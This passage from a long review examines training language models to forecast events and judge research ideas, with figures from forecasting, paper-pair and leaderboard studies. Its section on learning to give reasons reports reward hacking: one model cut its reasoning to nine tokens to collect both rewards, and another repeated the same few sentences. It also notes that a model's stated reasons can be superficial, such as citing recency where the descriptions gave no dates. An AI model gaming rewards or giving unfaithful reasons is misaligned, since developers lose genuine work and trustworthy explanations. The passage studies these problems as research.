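| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 110,000 | Brier score | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | Log score | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Chandak and colleagues | about 52,000 | Accuracy plus Brier score | Accuracy up 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gain |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 events, 3,965 forecasts | Brier score | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5% |

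Lower Brier scores are better. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scores are on a different scale. The other rows aren't directly comparable either, because each study used its own test questions. The 0.190 score comes from combining seven forecasts. A single model trained on just the 10,000 Polymarket questions reached 0.199, so it is unclear how much the extra 100,000 questions helped.

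The same method works on models of very different sizes. Levy (2026) applied it to models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. The forecasting company Mantic applied it to a model with 120 billion parameters, using about 10,000 questions and a Brier reward, as described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

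Some of the improvement is better calibration, but the gains in accuracy show that the models also got better at picking the right outcome. Ye and colleagues separated the effects of finding better evidence and using it better. They gave other models the articles their forecaster had found before and after training. Every model's Brier score was better with the later articles than with the earlier ones, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained forecasters read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. So most of the gain came from judging the evidence better, which is encouraging for training taste.

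Training with a proper scoring rule can still produce overconfident forecasts. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the scores, which hides how bad an extreme mistake was. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained this way were below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. Ye and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence with little change in accuracy, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed it.

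When Chandak and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess made with low confidence earned very little reward. After they added a reward for accuracy, this fell to 4%. A model that chooses research needs a similar correction, since many of the best ideas are unlikely to work.

It is less clear whether AI forecasters add anything to what a crowd already knows. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on its benchmark. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) then compared 527 entries on that benchmark with the market prices they had been given. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. A model that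 judges research ideas would seldom have a market price to copy.

Most of the gains come from backtests. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends testing on questions that were still open during training. In *FutureWorld* (2026), by contrast, Han, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on live questions. Every evening the models forecast up to 500 events due the next day. The system stored their reasoning, collected the outcomes a day later and only then updated the models, which improved over successive rounds. This shows that training can work with a real delay, but the delay was only one day.

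### What happens during the wait

A long wait delays the first labels but doesn't necessarily reduce how many arrive each day after that. If a developer records 500 predictions a day and each takes three years to resolve, no labels arrive for three years, and then 500 arrive every day. But by then the model that made the predictions will be perhaps ten generations old, so its stored reasoning won't be much use for training a successor. The developer can ask the new model the old questions, but its training data may contain the answers. Chandak and colleagues note that their own dataset loses value for this reason as companies release models with later training cutoffs.

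The field also changes during the wait for results. In 2023 a researcher had good reason to avoid any experiment that needed an AI agent to work unaided for a day, and a model trained on projects from that year might still advise against it now. Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs from the year it was trained on, 30 points better than chance, and loses a fifth of its remaining advantage each year. After three years, it would be right on about 65%.

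A backtest uses past ideas whose results are already known, which avoids the wait but doesn't correct for changes in the field since those ideas were proposed. If the label is how an idea stands after three years, a developer working at the end of 2026 can use only ideas from 2023 or earlier. The trained model will judge ideas from 2027, when its newest training examples will be more than three years old. Citations have the same problem because they take years to accumulate, even if a developer can download them quickly.

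Long delays also make it harder to keep early results out of a backtest. The training data of a model with a December 2025 cutoff contains no outcomes from December 2026, but it may include two years of reactions to an idea from 2023. If so, the model's prediction depends partly on early results, while research taste is supposed to mean judging an idea without them.

In long projects, one result also has to serve as feedback on many decisions. Suppose a project involves 21 equally important decisions, each with an even chance of being good, and succeeds if most of them are. The outcome then matches the quality of any one decision only 59% of the time. A model that learns about that decision from the outcome is using a label with an error rate of e = 0.41, and needs about 32 times as many projects as it would if somebody graded the decision directly.

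*AlphaBet* had this difficulty on a small scale. In one version, the model kept a notebook from one forecast date to the next. Training rewarded each forecast separately, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved later forecasts. This version did slightly worse than the one without a notebook, and Ye and colleagues leave the problem to future work. However, forecasting on several dates made better use of each late answer. Training on the same 1,028 events with only one forecast for each worsened the Brier score from 0.626 to 0.668. The advantage of several forecasts was largest for those made more than two weeks ahead. A developer could similarly have a model judge a research project at several stages and score every judgment against the final result, though this wouldn't add any new results.

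### Which ideas get labels

An idea gets a label only if someone chooses to test it, finishes the work and, in most cases, publishes the result. If a lab has 1,000 ideas, tries 100 and publishes the 20 that worked, a model trained on the lab's papers gets 20 successes and no failures. It can still learn which of the published ideas worked better, but little about what separates them from the 80 that failed, and nothing about the 900 that nobody tried.

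Selection can also create patterns that don't exist among ideas in general. Suppose a lab runs an idea if it is either cheap or very promising. All the expensive ideas it runs are then very promising, while many of the cheap ones aren't. A model trained on the results may learn that expensive ideas tend to succeed, even if cost and quality are unrelated across all 1,000 ideas.

Technical failures can also be left out of the training data. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) describes training a model to predict how fast graphics-chip code will run. The label is the measured speed, so code that fails to run has no label and is excluded. That makes sense for predicting speed, but the model gets no practice at predicting whether code will work, which is often what a programmer most needs to know.

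Waiting for answers can also introduce selection bias. Consider the question "Will anyone prove this theorem before 2030?" If it has an answer in 2026, the answer must be yes, because a no has to wait until 2030. A model trained then only on resolved questions of this kind would learn that such theorems always get proved. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test set by keeping only questions that were originally due to close before they built it. A developer who labels research projects could do the same by fixing a date in advance and counting every project that began early enough, including those that had produced nothing by that date.

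When a lab runs some of its low-rated ideas to get labels, it should pick them at random. If it runs 10% of them, it can count each result ten times in training to make up for the ones it didn't run. These labels take a lot of resources, since the lab expects most of the runs to fail, and the extra weight gives a few lucky or unlucky results a large influence.

### Early results in place of late ones

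Developers can shorten the wait for a label by using a *surrogate outcome*, an early measurement that stands in for a later one. Medical researchers do this when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. In machine learning, a developer might use a model's error after one day of training to predict its error after a month.

To stand in for a late result, an early result must do more than correlate with it. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition in 1989. Applied to research, it requires that once you know the early result, knowing which idea produced it shouldn't help you predict the late one any better. A developer who learns the link between the two results from old projects must also assume that it still holds for new ones.

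In the best-known failure, a trial in the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more patients died on them than on placebo, because the drugs also affected survival in ways the heartbeat measurements didn't capture.

Something similar happens when researchers train neural networks. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Lowering it usually reduces the error at once, because the network stops overshooting, but the network then improves more slowly. Suppose one team lowers the rate on the first day and another waits three weeks. The first team will probably be ahead after a day and behind after a month. Prentice's condition fails because the early error doesn't show how much each network can still improve.

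If the winner after one day is also the late winner in 80% of comparisons, the other 20% of one-day labels are wrong, and these errors are concentrated in ideas that trade later progress for an early gain. A model trained on one-day results would therefore learn to recommend lowering the learning rate too soon. A developer who mistook the errors for random noise might collect 2.8 times as many results to compensate, but the model would then make this bad recommendation more reliably.

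## Models trained on published machine-learning results

Published papers are a large and cheap source of labels, because somebody has already paid for the experiments. Machine-learning papers are especially convenient because most report scores on shared benchmarks, so a program can extract which of two methods did better. But the scores tend to favor the researchers' own method, because researchers usually hope it wins and they choose which methods to compare, how carefully to tune each one and whether to publish. A developer can't correct this bias by collecting more papers, as they could with random errors.

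Two studies have trained language models on labels of this kind, one using conference papers and the other using public leaderboards. In both, the best trained model was right on about 77% of the main test pairs, far more than before training. It is less clear what the models learned to recognise.

### Pairs from conference papers

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task. Each example summarizes two ideas, such as two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules), and lists the benchmarks on which a paper tested them. The summaries leave out all results. The idea that won on most of the benchmarks is labeled the better one, even if it won narrowly on three and lost badly on two.

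The dataset has 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. All the test pairs come from papers published after the base model's knowledge cutoff, and people checked each pair. They most often found reversed win conditions, where the software had treated a higher score as better on a measure such as perplexity, for which lower is better. They also found invented scores, benchmark names confused with metric names, and unfair comparisons in which one method was included only to mark a ceiling or a floor. Reversed win conditions are the most worrying for training, because software that gets a measure's direction wrong once may get it wrong in every paper that uses that measure.

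The system combines a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, with an agent that retrieves related papers. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from just over 50% to 77%. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, did no better than guessing, even with the same retrieval. This is good evidence that the retrieved papers didn't give the answers away, since o3 would probably have scored higher if they had.

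Asking a model to write out its reasoning before choosing between two ideas made its predictions worse. Perhaps the model can argue fluently for either idea, and its choice then follows whichever argument it wrote.

### The comparison with experts

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing. The experts were right on 22 of 45 pairs from that field (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points for the system and 15 for the experts.

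The system and the experts judged the same 45 pairs, so the comparison depends on the pairs that only one of them got right. The system must have had seven more of these than the experts. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the split was 8 to 1, 6.5% if it was 9 to 2, and about 20% if it was 15 to 8, which is roughly the split to expect if their mistakes were unrelated. So the system probably beat these experts, but 45 pairs are too few to show by how much.

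The experts did no better than chance, although choosing between research ideas is part of their job. This may be because the task is very hard, or because experts rarely have to choose from two short summaries without seeing the code or talking to the people involved.

The most relevant test started with 35 unpublished ideas for new prompting methods, about half written by an AI agent and half by NLP researchers. Other researchers carried them out, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on, and dropped the pairs that tied. The 35 ideas probably overlap with those in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, for which 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas.

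That left 33 pairs, of which the system got 21 right (63.6%). The 95% interval is about 47% to 78%, and random guessing would do at least this well 8% of the time. Random guessing may also be too weak a comparison, because if 21 of the 33 new ideas lost to their baselines, always picking the baseline would score the same. Still, the system's accuracy was close to its 64.4% on published NLP pairs, so there is no sign that it drops sharply on unpublished work.

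### Pairs from leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan took their labels from Papers with Code, a now-closed website that ranked published methods by benchmark score. They started from 1,918 NLP leaderboards. For each entry, a language model found the paper that introduced the method and described the idea without its name, date or results. People checked the descriptions in the test set and found about 4% incomplete and 8% wrong.

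Each label applies to a single benchmark, so the same idea can win on one and lose on another. Mule and colleagues argue that a majority vote across benchmarks blurs these differences. They rescaled the scores on each leaderboard and kept pairs that differed by about one, two or three standard deviations, which they called hard, medium and easy. This produced 11,488 pairs, 869 of them for testing. The dataset leaves out near ties, where good judgment would be most useful.

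The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, that were trained in different ways. It shows how often each version picked the better of two ideas both times when the pair was presented in each order, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

| Model | NLP leaderboards (869 pairs) | Other fields (705 pairs) | Test set from Wen and colleagues (1,750 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
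| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained to reason, first algorithm (DAPO) | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Trained to reason, second algorithm (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

Most of the rise from 20% to 77% came from greater consistency. The untrained model picked the same idea in both orders on only 29% of pairs, but it was right on 69% of those. After fine-tuning, it was consistent on 94% of pairs and right on 82% of those. If only its consistency had improved, it would have scored about 65%. This split is rough, because the pairs on which the untrained model was consistent may have been unusually easy. GPT-5 was right 69% of the time on the same measure, so the fine-tuned model's lead over it is real.

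GPT-5's accuracy did not rise with the size of the gap between the two ideas. It scored 62% on the hard pairs and 56% on the easy ones, while the small fine-tuned model scored 71% and 85%. Showing GPT-5 three solved examples didn't help. The small model evidently learned something from its thousands of training pairs that GPT-5 lacked or didn't use. It could have learned which ideas work, or patterns specific to this dataset.

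### Learning to give reasons

Mule and colleagues also wanted a model that explains its choices. An earlier version of the study, *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, describes such models as transparent filters that could help people oversee AI-driven science.

The researchers' first attempt used reinforcement learning alone, with a large reward for naming the winner and a small one for using the right format. Late in training, the model's answers grew very long and its rewards fell. It then stopped reasoning and wrote only nine tokens, just enough to collect both rewards, and its accuracy recovered. When the researchers penalised short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before naming a winner. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

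Mule and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning the model on explanations from published papers. They found 170 training pairs for which a paper had compared both ideas and explained why one did better. Fine-tuning alone brought the model to only 37.5%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.4%. The model's reasoning was coherent with the first of the two algorithms in the table. With the second, it shrank over time to superficial claims, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

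The version that gave no reasons scored highest on the main test, at 77.1%, and even the model that had stopped reasoning reached 72.7%. So the written arguments added little to accuracy on familiar leaderboards. They may have helped elsewhere, since the models trained to reason scored about three points higher on other fields. Even so, the stated reason may not be the one that decided the answer.

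### When a paper's own method wins

A model could do well on pairs from papers without judging the ideas if it can tell which method the paper's authors invented, because published methods nearly always beat the methods their inventors compare them with. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. According to a summary in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of the 82 articles claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

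SMOTE is a popular way to create artificial examples of a rare category, and dozens of papers propose improvements to it. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted the individual comparisons in those papers and found that the new method beat SMOTE in 79% of those that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrank when researchers used a strong learning algorithm and tuned its decision threshold. A guesser who always picked the new method would have scored 79% on the original papers' comparisons, slightly more than either trained model scored on its own test set, while learning almost nothing about which methods are worth using.

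The bias can matter even if it affects only some pairs. Suppose two thirds of the pairs in a test set compare a paper's own method with a baseline, and the paper's method wins 90% of the time. A guesser that always picks the paper's method in those pairs and chooses at random in the rest scores ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.5, or about 77%.

To use this shortcut, the model has to identify the paper's own method from a summary. This may be possible because the new method would tend to look more complex and specialised. Authors describe their own method at length and a baseline in a few lines, and a new method is often the old one with a component added.

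To stress-test their system, Wen and colleagues showed a language model small random samples of ideas the system had preferred or rejected, and asked how the two groups differed. After 500 rounds, they kept 289 features that split the test set reasonably evenly. On average, the system was right on 81% of pairs where the winning idea had the feature and 69% of pairs where it didn't. For 255 of the 289 features, accuracy was at least 62% on pairs where the winner lacked the feature.

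These results show that the system doesn't rely entirely on one simple feature. For example, it didn't simply prefer mathematically complex ideas or entirely new ones over small changes to existing methods. But 34 features failed the test, and Wen and colleagues single out two as representative: the preferred ideas were more complex and more specialised. One would expect both if the system had partly learned to spot the authors' own method. The system was still right on about 61% of the pairs where the 34 features pointed the wrong way, so they can't explain all of its success. Testing features one at a time could also miss a shortcut that combines many weak clues.

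The poor results of o3 and the human experts are evidence against an obvious shortcut, which is to pick the paper's own method. NLP researchers know that papers report good results for their own methods, so the experts should have scored well above 49% if the summaries made it plain which one that was. The system may still have learned a subtler pattern that becomes visible only after thousands of examples. The best test would be to score it separately on pairs where neither idea was the paper's own, such as two baselines that the authors had no reason to favour.

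Developers can also choose labels that reduce the problem. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) found that new methods for feature selection (choosing which measurements a model should use) win less often when their authors test them on more datasets or against more baselines. A developer could give more weight to papers with many comparisons, though this would favour fields where experiments need few resources.

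### What leaderboards fix and what they don't

Leaderboards avoid part of this bias because most entries are scores that a method's inventors reported for it. In a typical pair of entries, each idea had someone who wanted it to do well, whereas when a single paper compares two ideas, usually only one did.

Some leaderboard entries come from papers that reran another group's method, and researchers often get poor results from methods that aren't theirs. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected 27,723 results from 885 papers on learning from networks of connected items. In 67% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly worse than it had in an earlier paper. In 38.5% of the cases, using the better score would have closed at least half the gap between the method and the best known result.

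Part of that 67% is luck, because a paper with many results has many chances to fall below an earlier score, and the best of several earlier scores is itself partly due to luck. Ritzert didn't correct for the number of comparisons. But the size of the gaps suggests that many labels would change if somebody tuned both methods properly.

Leaderboards also combine results from different experimental setups. Ritzert lists this as a limitation of his own leaderboard, because even people find it hard to tell whether two results are comparable. *AxCell* (2020), which describes software that helped Papers with Code extract results from papers, reports that the best baseline's perplexity varied by more than 50 points among language-modelling papers submitted to one conference in 2018. With differences that large, which result in a pair is better can depend more on how the two groups ran their experiments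 than on which idea was better.

Many entries on these leaderboards are also whole language models, which differ in size and training data as well as in method. The largest group of pairs in the dataset, 864, comes from a benchmark of short programming problems. A model that learns to pick the bigger network will do well there, but that won't help a researcher choose between two ideas for the same network.

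### Newer ideas usually win

Scores on a leaderboard rise over time, so the later of two ideas usually scores higher. In Mule and colleagues' test set, the newer idea scored higher in 482 of the 667 pairs from different years, or 72%. The descriptions leave out dates, but a reader who knows the field can often guess the period from the techniques.

The table compares their fine-tuned model with a simple rule that always picks the newer idea and gets half of the same-year pairs right.

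| Test pairs | Number | Fine-tuned model | Always pick the newer idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer idea won | 482 | 84.9% | 100% |
| Older idea won | 185 | 69.7% | 0% |
| Both from the same year | 202 | 65.4% | 50% |
| All | 869 | 77.1% | 67.1% |

The rule beats GPT-5's score of 61.1% without using the content of the ideas, so beating GPT-5 on this dataset isn't strong evidence of taste. But the fine-tuned model clearly learned more than the rule, because it was right on most of the pairs where the older idea won. It also scored above 50% on same-year pairs, by a margin well beyond chance.

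Mule and colleagues found the preference for newer ideas in nearly all their trained models. They argue that it isn't a flaw, because newer methods tend to be better and a good forecaster should account for that. This is fair if the aim is to predict leaderboards, but a lab choosing its next experiment is comparing ideas that all date from the same month. For that lab, the 65% on same-year pairs is a better estimate of the model's accuracy than the overall 77%. Harder pairs don't fully explain the lower figure, because among hard pairs alone the model scored 80% when the newer idea won and 63% when both ideas came from the same year.

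Description length matters less. The better idea had the longer description in 52% of test pairs, so always picking the longer one would barely beat chance. The fine-tuned model was about equally accurate whether the better idea had the longer or the shorter description. The model that learned to reason with the first algorithm favoured longer descriptions, scoring 77% when the better idea had the longer one and 65% when it had the shorter one. Rewording the better idea made no significant difference to any of the models.

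The preference for newer ideas also makes it harder to interpret the models' success on the other study's test set. A paper's own method is nearly always newer than its baselines, so this preference would help on both the test set and the leaderboard data. The test set shares no ideas with the leaderboard training data, and a different group built it differently, but the 67.5% score could still partly reflect a preference for newer ideas rather than something more general that the model learned. The model with that score is also the one that began justifying its choices by calling an idea more recent. Wen and colleagues report that recency didn't mislead their own system, but that finding may not apply to a model trained on leaderboards.

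### Results the models may have read

A model may also remember a method's results from its original training. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues test on papers published after the base model's cutoff date. Some papers circulate as preprints months before a conference publishes them, so the base model may still have seen a few, but o3's poor score suggests that the answers weren't widely available.

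The main test by Mule and colleagues lacks this protection. No idea appears in both the training and test sets, but the two sets cover the same leaderboards and years. Qwen3 also has no published training cutoff date. Mule and colleagues give three reasons to think that memory played little part.

According to the paper, the model sees only the benchmark's goal and a description of each idea, with no scores. But a model can recognise a well-known method from a description of how it works and recall that it succeeded.

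The next reason is that memorising the answers would mean storing the outcomes of pairs across 1,918 leaderboards, but a model could get by with storing much less. A leaderboard with 20 ideas has 190 pairs, and a model that roughly remembers how good each idea was can pick the better idea in most of them.

Their last argument is that models do badly before fine-tuning, so the answers can't simply be in memory. However, Qwen3 did badly before fine-tuning mostly because its choice often changed with the order of the ideas. When it picked the same idea in both orders, it was right 69% of the time, so it already had some ability to pick the better idea. Fine-tuning may have trained it to use what was already in its memory.

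To test this directly, Mule and colleagues built the set of 705 pairs from 2024 or later papers in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The trained Qwen3 models scored between 41% and 49% on these pairs. They were consistent on roughly three quarters of them, and were right on about 57% to 63% of those. That is better than guessing but much worse than the 82% on familiar leaderboards.

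This drop doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the new pairs come from unfamiliar fields and include near ties, which the main test leaves out. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1, the only small model with a known cutoff before 2024, scored 31% on the new pairs and 56.5% on the main test.

The strictest version of the test uses only papers from 2025, which leaves 52 pairs. The best trained model got 30 of them right (57.7%) and GPT-5 got 25. Mule and colleagues take this as evidence that training, not memory, explains the improvement. The untrained models scored between 4% and 23% on the same pairs, so training did make the answers more consistent. But the best model's five-pair lead over GPT-5 is well within the margin of error.

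### Later tests

The closest thing to a replication of the first study is a test by Mule and colleagues on its data. Their model scored 67.5%, which they describe as beating a system 50 times larger by 16 points. That system, GPT-4.1 with retrieval but without fine-tuning, scored 51.4%. The fine-tuned version scored 77% on the 1,585 pairs in the published test set, so training on pairs from papers still appears to work better for predicting pairs from papers. It is encouraging that a small model trained on quite different labels came within 10 points of that score.

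*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) avoids the problem of authors favouring their own method by using 18,438 pairs of programs written for machine-learning tasks, labelled by running the programs. Always picking the more complex solution scored 50.8%, barely better than guessing, although complexity may help to identify a paper's own method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and GPT-5.1, neither trained for this task, scored 61.5% and 58.8%. Results can therefore be partly predictable even when nobody is promoting either method, though the models' advantage over guessing was modest.

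Untrained models have improved since then. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to working programs and then ran the changed programs. Five models predicted whether each change would raise or lower the program's score, given the task, the current code and its score, and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 82% of the changes, GPT-6 Astra for 76%, and the weakest model for 69%. None of the five had special training for this, and none could have read the results, because the experiments were new.

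These figures aren't directly comparable with those from pairs of published ideas, because the models saw the exact code and Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the score worse. A predictor could get many directions right by identifying those changes, although plenty of changes had the opposite of the intended effect. Even so, the two training studies compared their models with o3 and GPT-5, and their results don't show that a model today needs thousands of published labels to beat guessing. Labels can also come from records of a lab's own experiments, as in *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), or from citation counts, as in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026).

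Being able to predict which of two ideas will win is also not enough to choose the best of many. When Mule and colleagues used pairwise predictions to rank all the ideas on a leaderboard, their best model on unfamiliar fields put the right idea first on 41% of the leaderboards, compared with 43% for GPT-5. They acknowledge that they haven't shown how much the model would help in a real search for ideas. In *rTaste*, agents ranked their own proposed experiments before anyone had run them. Their top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks did, but there was no evidence that they were better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first.

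## Learning from experiments run inside the research loop

A lab that runs its own experiments avoids several problems with published results. It can record failures, tune every idea equally and test ideas whose results can't have been available to any model. The results also arrive within hours or days. But the lab has to pay for the experiments behind every label, and short experiments answer only some of the questions a researcher cares about.

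### The price of a label

For *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, researchers at Amazon and four universities ran 2,653 experiments in nine *environments*, each with a fixed starting model, data, computing budget and test. Each experiment changed part of the starting setup, such as the learning-rate schedule, and measured how much better or worse the result was. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours (hours on one H100, a chip widely used to train AI), or about 65 per label. At the $3 per GPU-hour that the researchers assume, each label cost just under $200.

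The table shows how the price varied and how well a language model ranked new experiments by their results, with and without records of earlier experiments from the same environment. A rank correlation of 1 means the model put the experiments in exactly the right order.

| Environment | Experiments | GPU-hours per label | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
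| Making a chatbot answer faster | 555 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Training a small language model (OLMo3-100M) | 480 | 18 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Teaching a model maths from its own answers | 280 | 37 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Training four other small language models | 528 | 68 | tested differently | tested differently |
| Training a diffusion model, which fills in text out of order | 661 | 72 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning for writing code | 149 | 407 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

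In the environment for reinforcement learning on code, each label cost about $1,200 because each experiment trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Records also helped least here, perhaps because the model saw only 34 of them.

Labels from one environment cost less than they seem to, because all the experiments share a starting point and a developer can compare any two. The 480 experiments on OLMo3-100M yield 114,960 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent comparisons, but a published paper rarely offers more than a few fair pairs. However, the language models trained from scratch here have under 200 million parameters, and finding out what works in a model a thousand times larger would cost far more than $200.

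### Research world models

A *research world model* predicts what an experiment will show before anyone runs it. It receives a description of the environment E, a proposed change a and a history H of earlier experiments, and returns a predicted gain:

ĝ = M(E, a, H)

Each entry in the history lists an environment, a change and the measured gain. The gain is the improvement over the unchanged starting setup, so it is negative if the change did harm. Because results vary between runs, the prediction target is the median gain.

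In the main tests, M was Claude Opus 5 and the history was text in its prompt. The model's weights didn't change, so without the records it is no better at judging experiments than before. This lets a lab give the same records to a newer model. In a comparison of 13 models on OLMo3-100M, the weakest model with records (0.64) ranked experiments slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning helped much less than records did. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

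Records from other environments helped too. Using five environments for training small language models, the researchers gave the model 244 records from four and asked it about 71 changes in the fifth. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. It rose in all five environments, though the 95% interval for the improvement included zero in two.

Records from other environments can mislead. Changes involving Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training), had mostly helped in other environments. A simple statistical method that looks up the most similar past experiments therefore predicted that a Muon variant would improve the model in Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But Nanochat's starting setup already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Unlike the lookup method, Claude could take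 the starting setup into account, and without any records it predicted that the variant would make the model worse by 0.035.

The researchers had the model pick 3 of 16 experiments to test whether better predictions lead to better choices. *Regret* is the gain from the best available experiment minus the gain from the best one picked. Records from the same environment cut regret by 58% on average, and records from other environments cut it by 52%.

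These reductions are small in absolute terms. The largest one the researchers highlight, 78% in the Qwen3 environment, lowered regret from 0.00094 to 0.00021 bits per byte. The score of the unchanged Qwen3 setup varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.005, several times the size of that reduction. Which of the 16 experiments scores best therefore depends partly on luck, and a lab that ran each choice once couldn't see the difference. Across the five environments, most of the improvement came from what Claude already knew, which lowered average regret from 0.0111 with random picks to 0.0025 without any records. Adding records from other environments lowered it to 0.0012.

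### A budget of 24 experiments

Research usually takes several rounds, with each result informing the next choice. In a simulation of this on OLMo3-100M, 16 new candidates arrived in each of eight rounds, and the model picked three per round and added their results to its history. The best gain it found was 15.8% larger when it started with 244 records from the same environment than when it started with none, and 11.6% larger when the 244 records came from other environments.

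The budget of 24 experiments doesn't include the compute used to produce the starting records. In the OLMo3-100M environment, an experiment takes about 18 GPU-hours on average, so 244 records take about 4,400 GPU-hours, the 24 experiments about 430, and all 128 candidates about 2,300. A lab that cared only about this one search should therefore skip the records and run every candidate. Collecting records is worthwhile if the lab reuses them across many searches, so it matters that they help in other environments.

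The predictions themselves are cheap. Scoring 16 candidates cost about $6, or 5% of what a typical experiment cost.

*AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model with fixed weights to choose experiments, but inside a working research agent. The agent improves machine-learning programs by changing the best one it has so far. Normally it writes one new version and runs it. Foster and colleagues had it write 15, which a language model then compared two at a time in a knockout tournament, using their code and the scores of earlier versions. They used comparisons because they had found models unreliable at predicting a version's actual score.

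Scores on the 20 benchmark tasks were scaled so that 0 is the worst score any agent got and 1 is the best published result. The ordinary agent averaged 0.684. Adding a judge raised the average to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the judge could run five-minute pilot experiments before choosing. Running all 15 versions every time and keeping the best, without counting the extra computing time, gave 0.748. Relative to that score, judgment alone achieved about 40% of the possible improvement and judgment with pilots about 70%. With either judge, the agent matched the ordinary agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, though, because the 95% intervals for the chance of beating the ordinary agent on a random task only just exclude 50%.

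Pilots made a larger difference in a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs. Models that only reasoned picked the better program 65–69% of the time, compared with 79% with a five-minute pilot and 84% with a four-hour one. The better program was the one that led to the higher score after further changes, which is closer to strategic taste than a program's own score is. But the agent had spent more time building on programs that scored well early, so the labels favour those programs. Pilots were less reliable when the judge removed the learning-rate schedule to save time, as one would expect if early results favour quick gains over later progress.

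### When the result is the reward

To make a model's judgment last beyond the prompt, a developer has to change the model's weights. The obvious way is to let the model propose ideas, run them and use the results as rewards. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two problems: training a small language model faster, and improving the algorithm that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. An AI system turned each idea into code and ran it.

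The first method was *evolutionary search*, which does not change the model's weights. In each round, the model was given earlier ideas and their results, and wrote some variants of the successful ones and some entirely new ideas. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the maths problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. It also cut the training time of the small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though human experts had reached 2.1 minutes. Two of the three models tested soon stopped finding better ideas.

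Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B to propose ideas, using each idea's measured performance as the reward and giving zero to ideas that failed to run. The average reward rose steadily on both problems, but the best idea in each round got no better. On the language-model problem, Qwen3-30B increasingly repeated two simple ideas, swapping a standard component for a similar one and averaging a language model's parameters over the course of training. Together, these rose from 51 of every 128 proposals at the start to 119 by the end. Qwen3-30B also wrote less and less reasoning before it answered.

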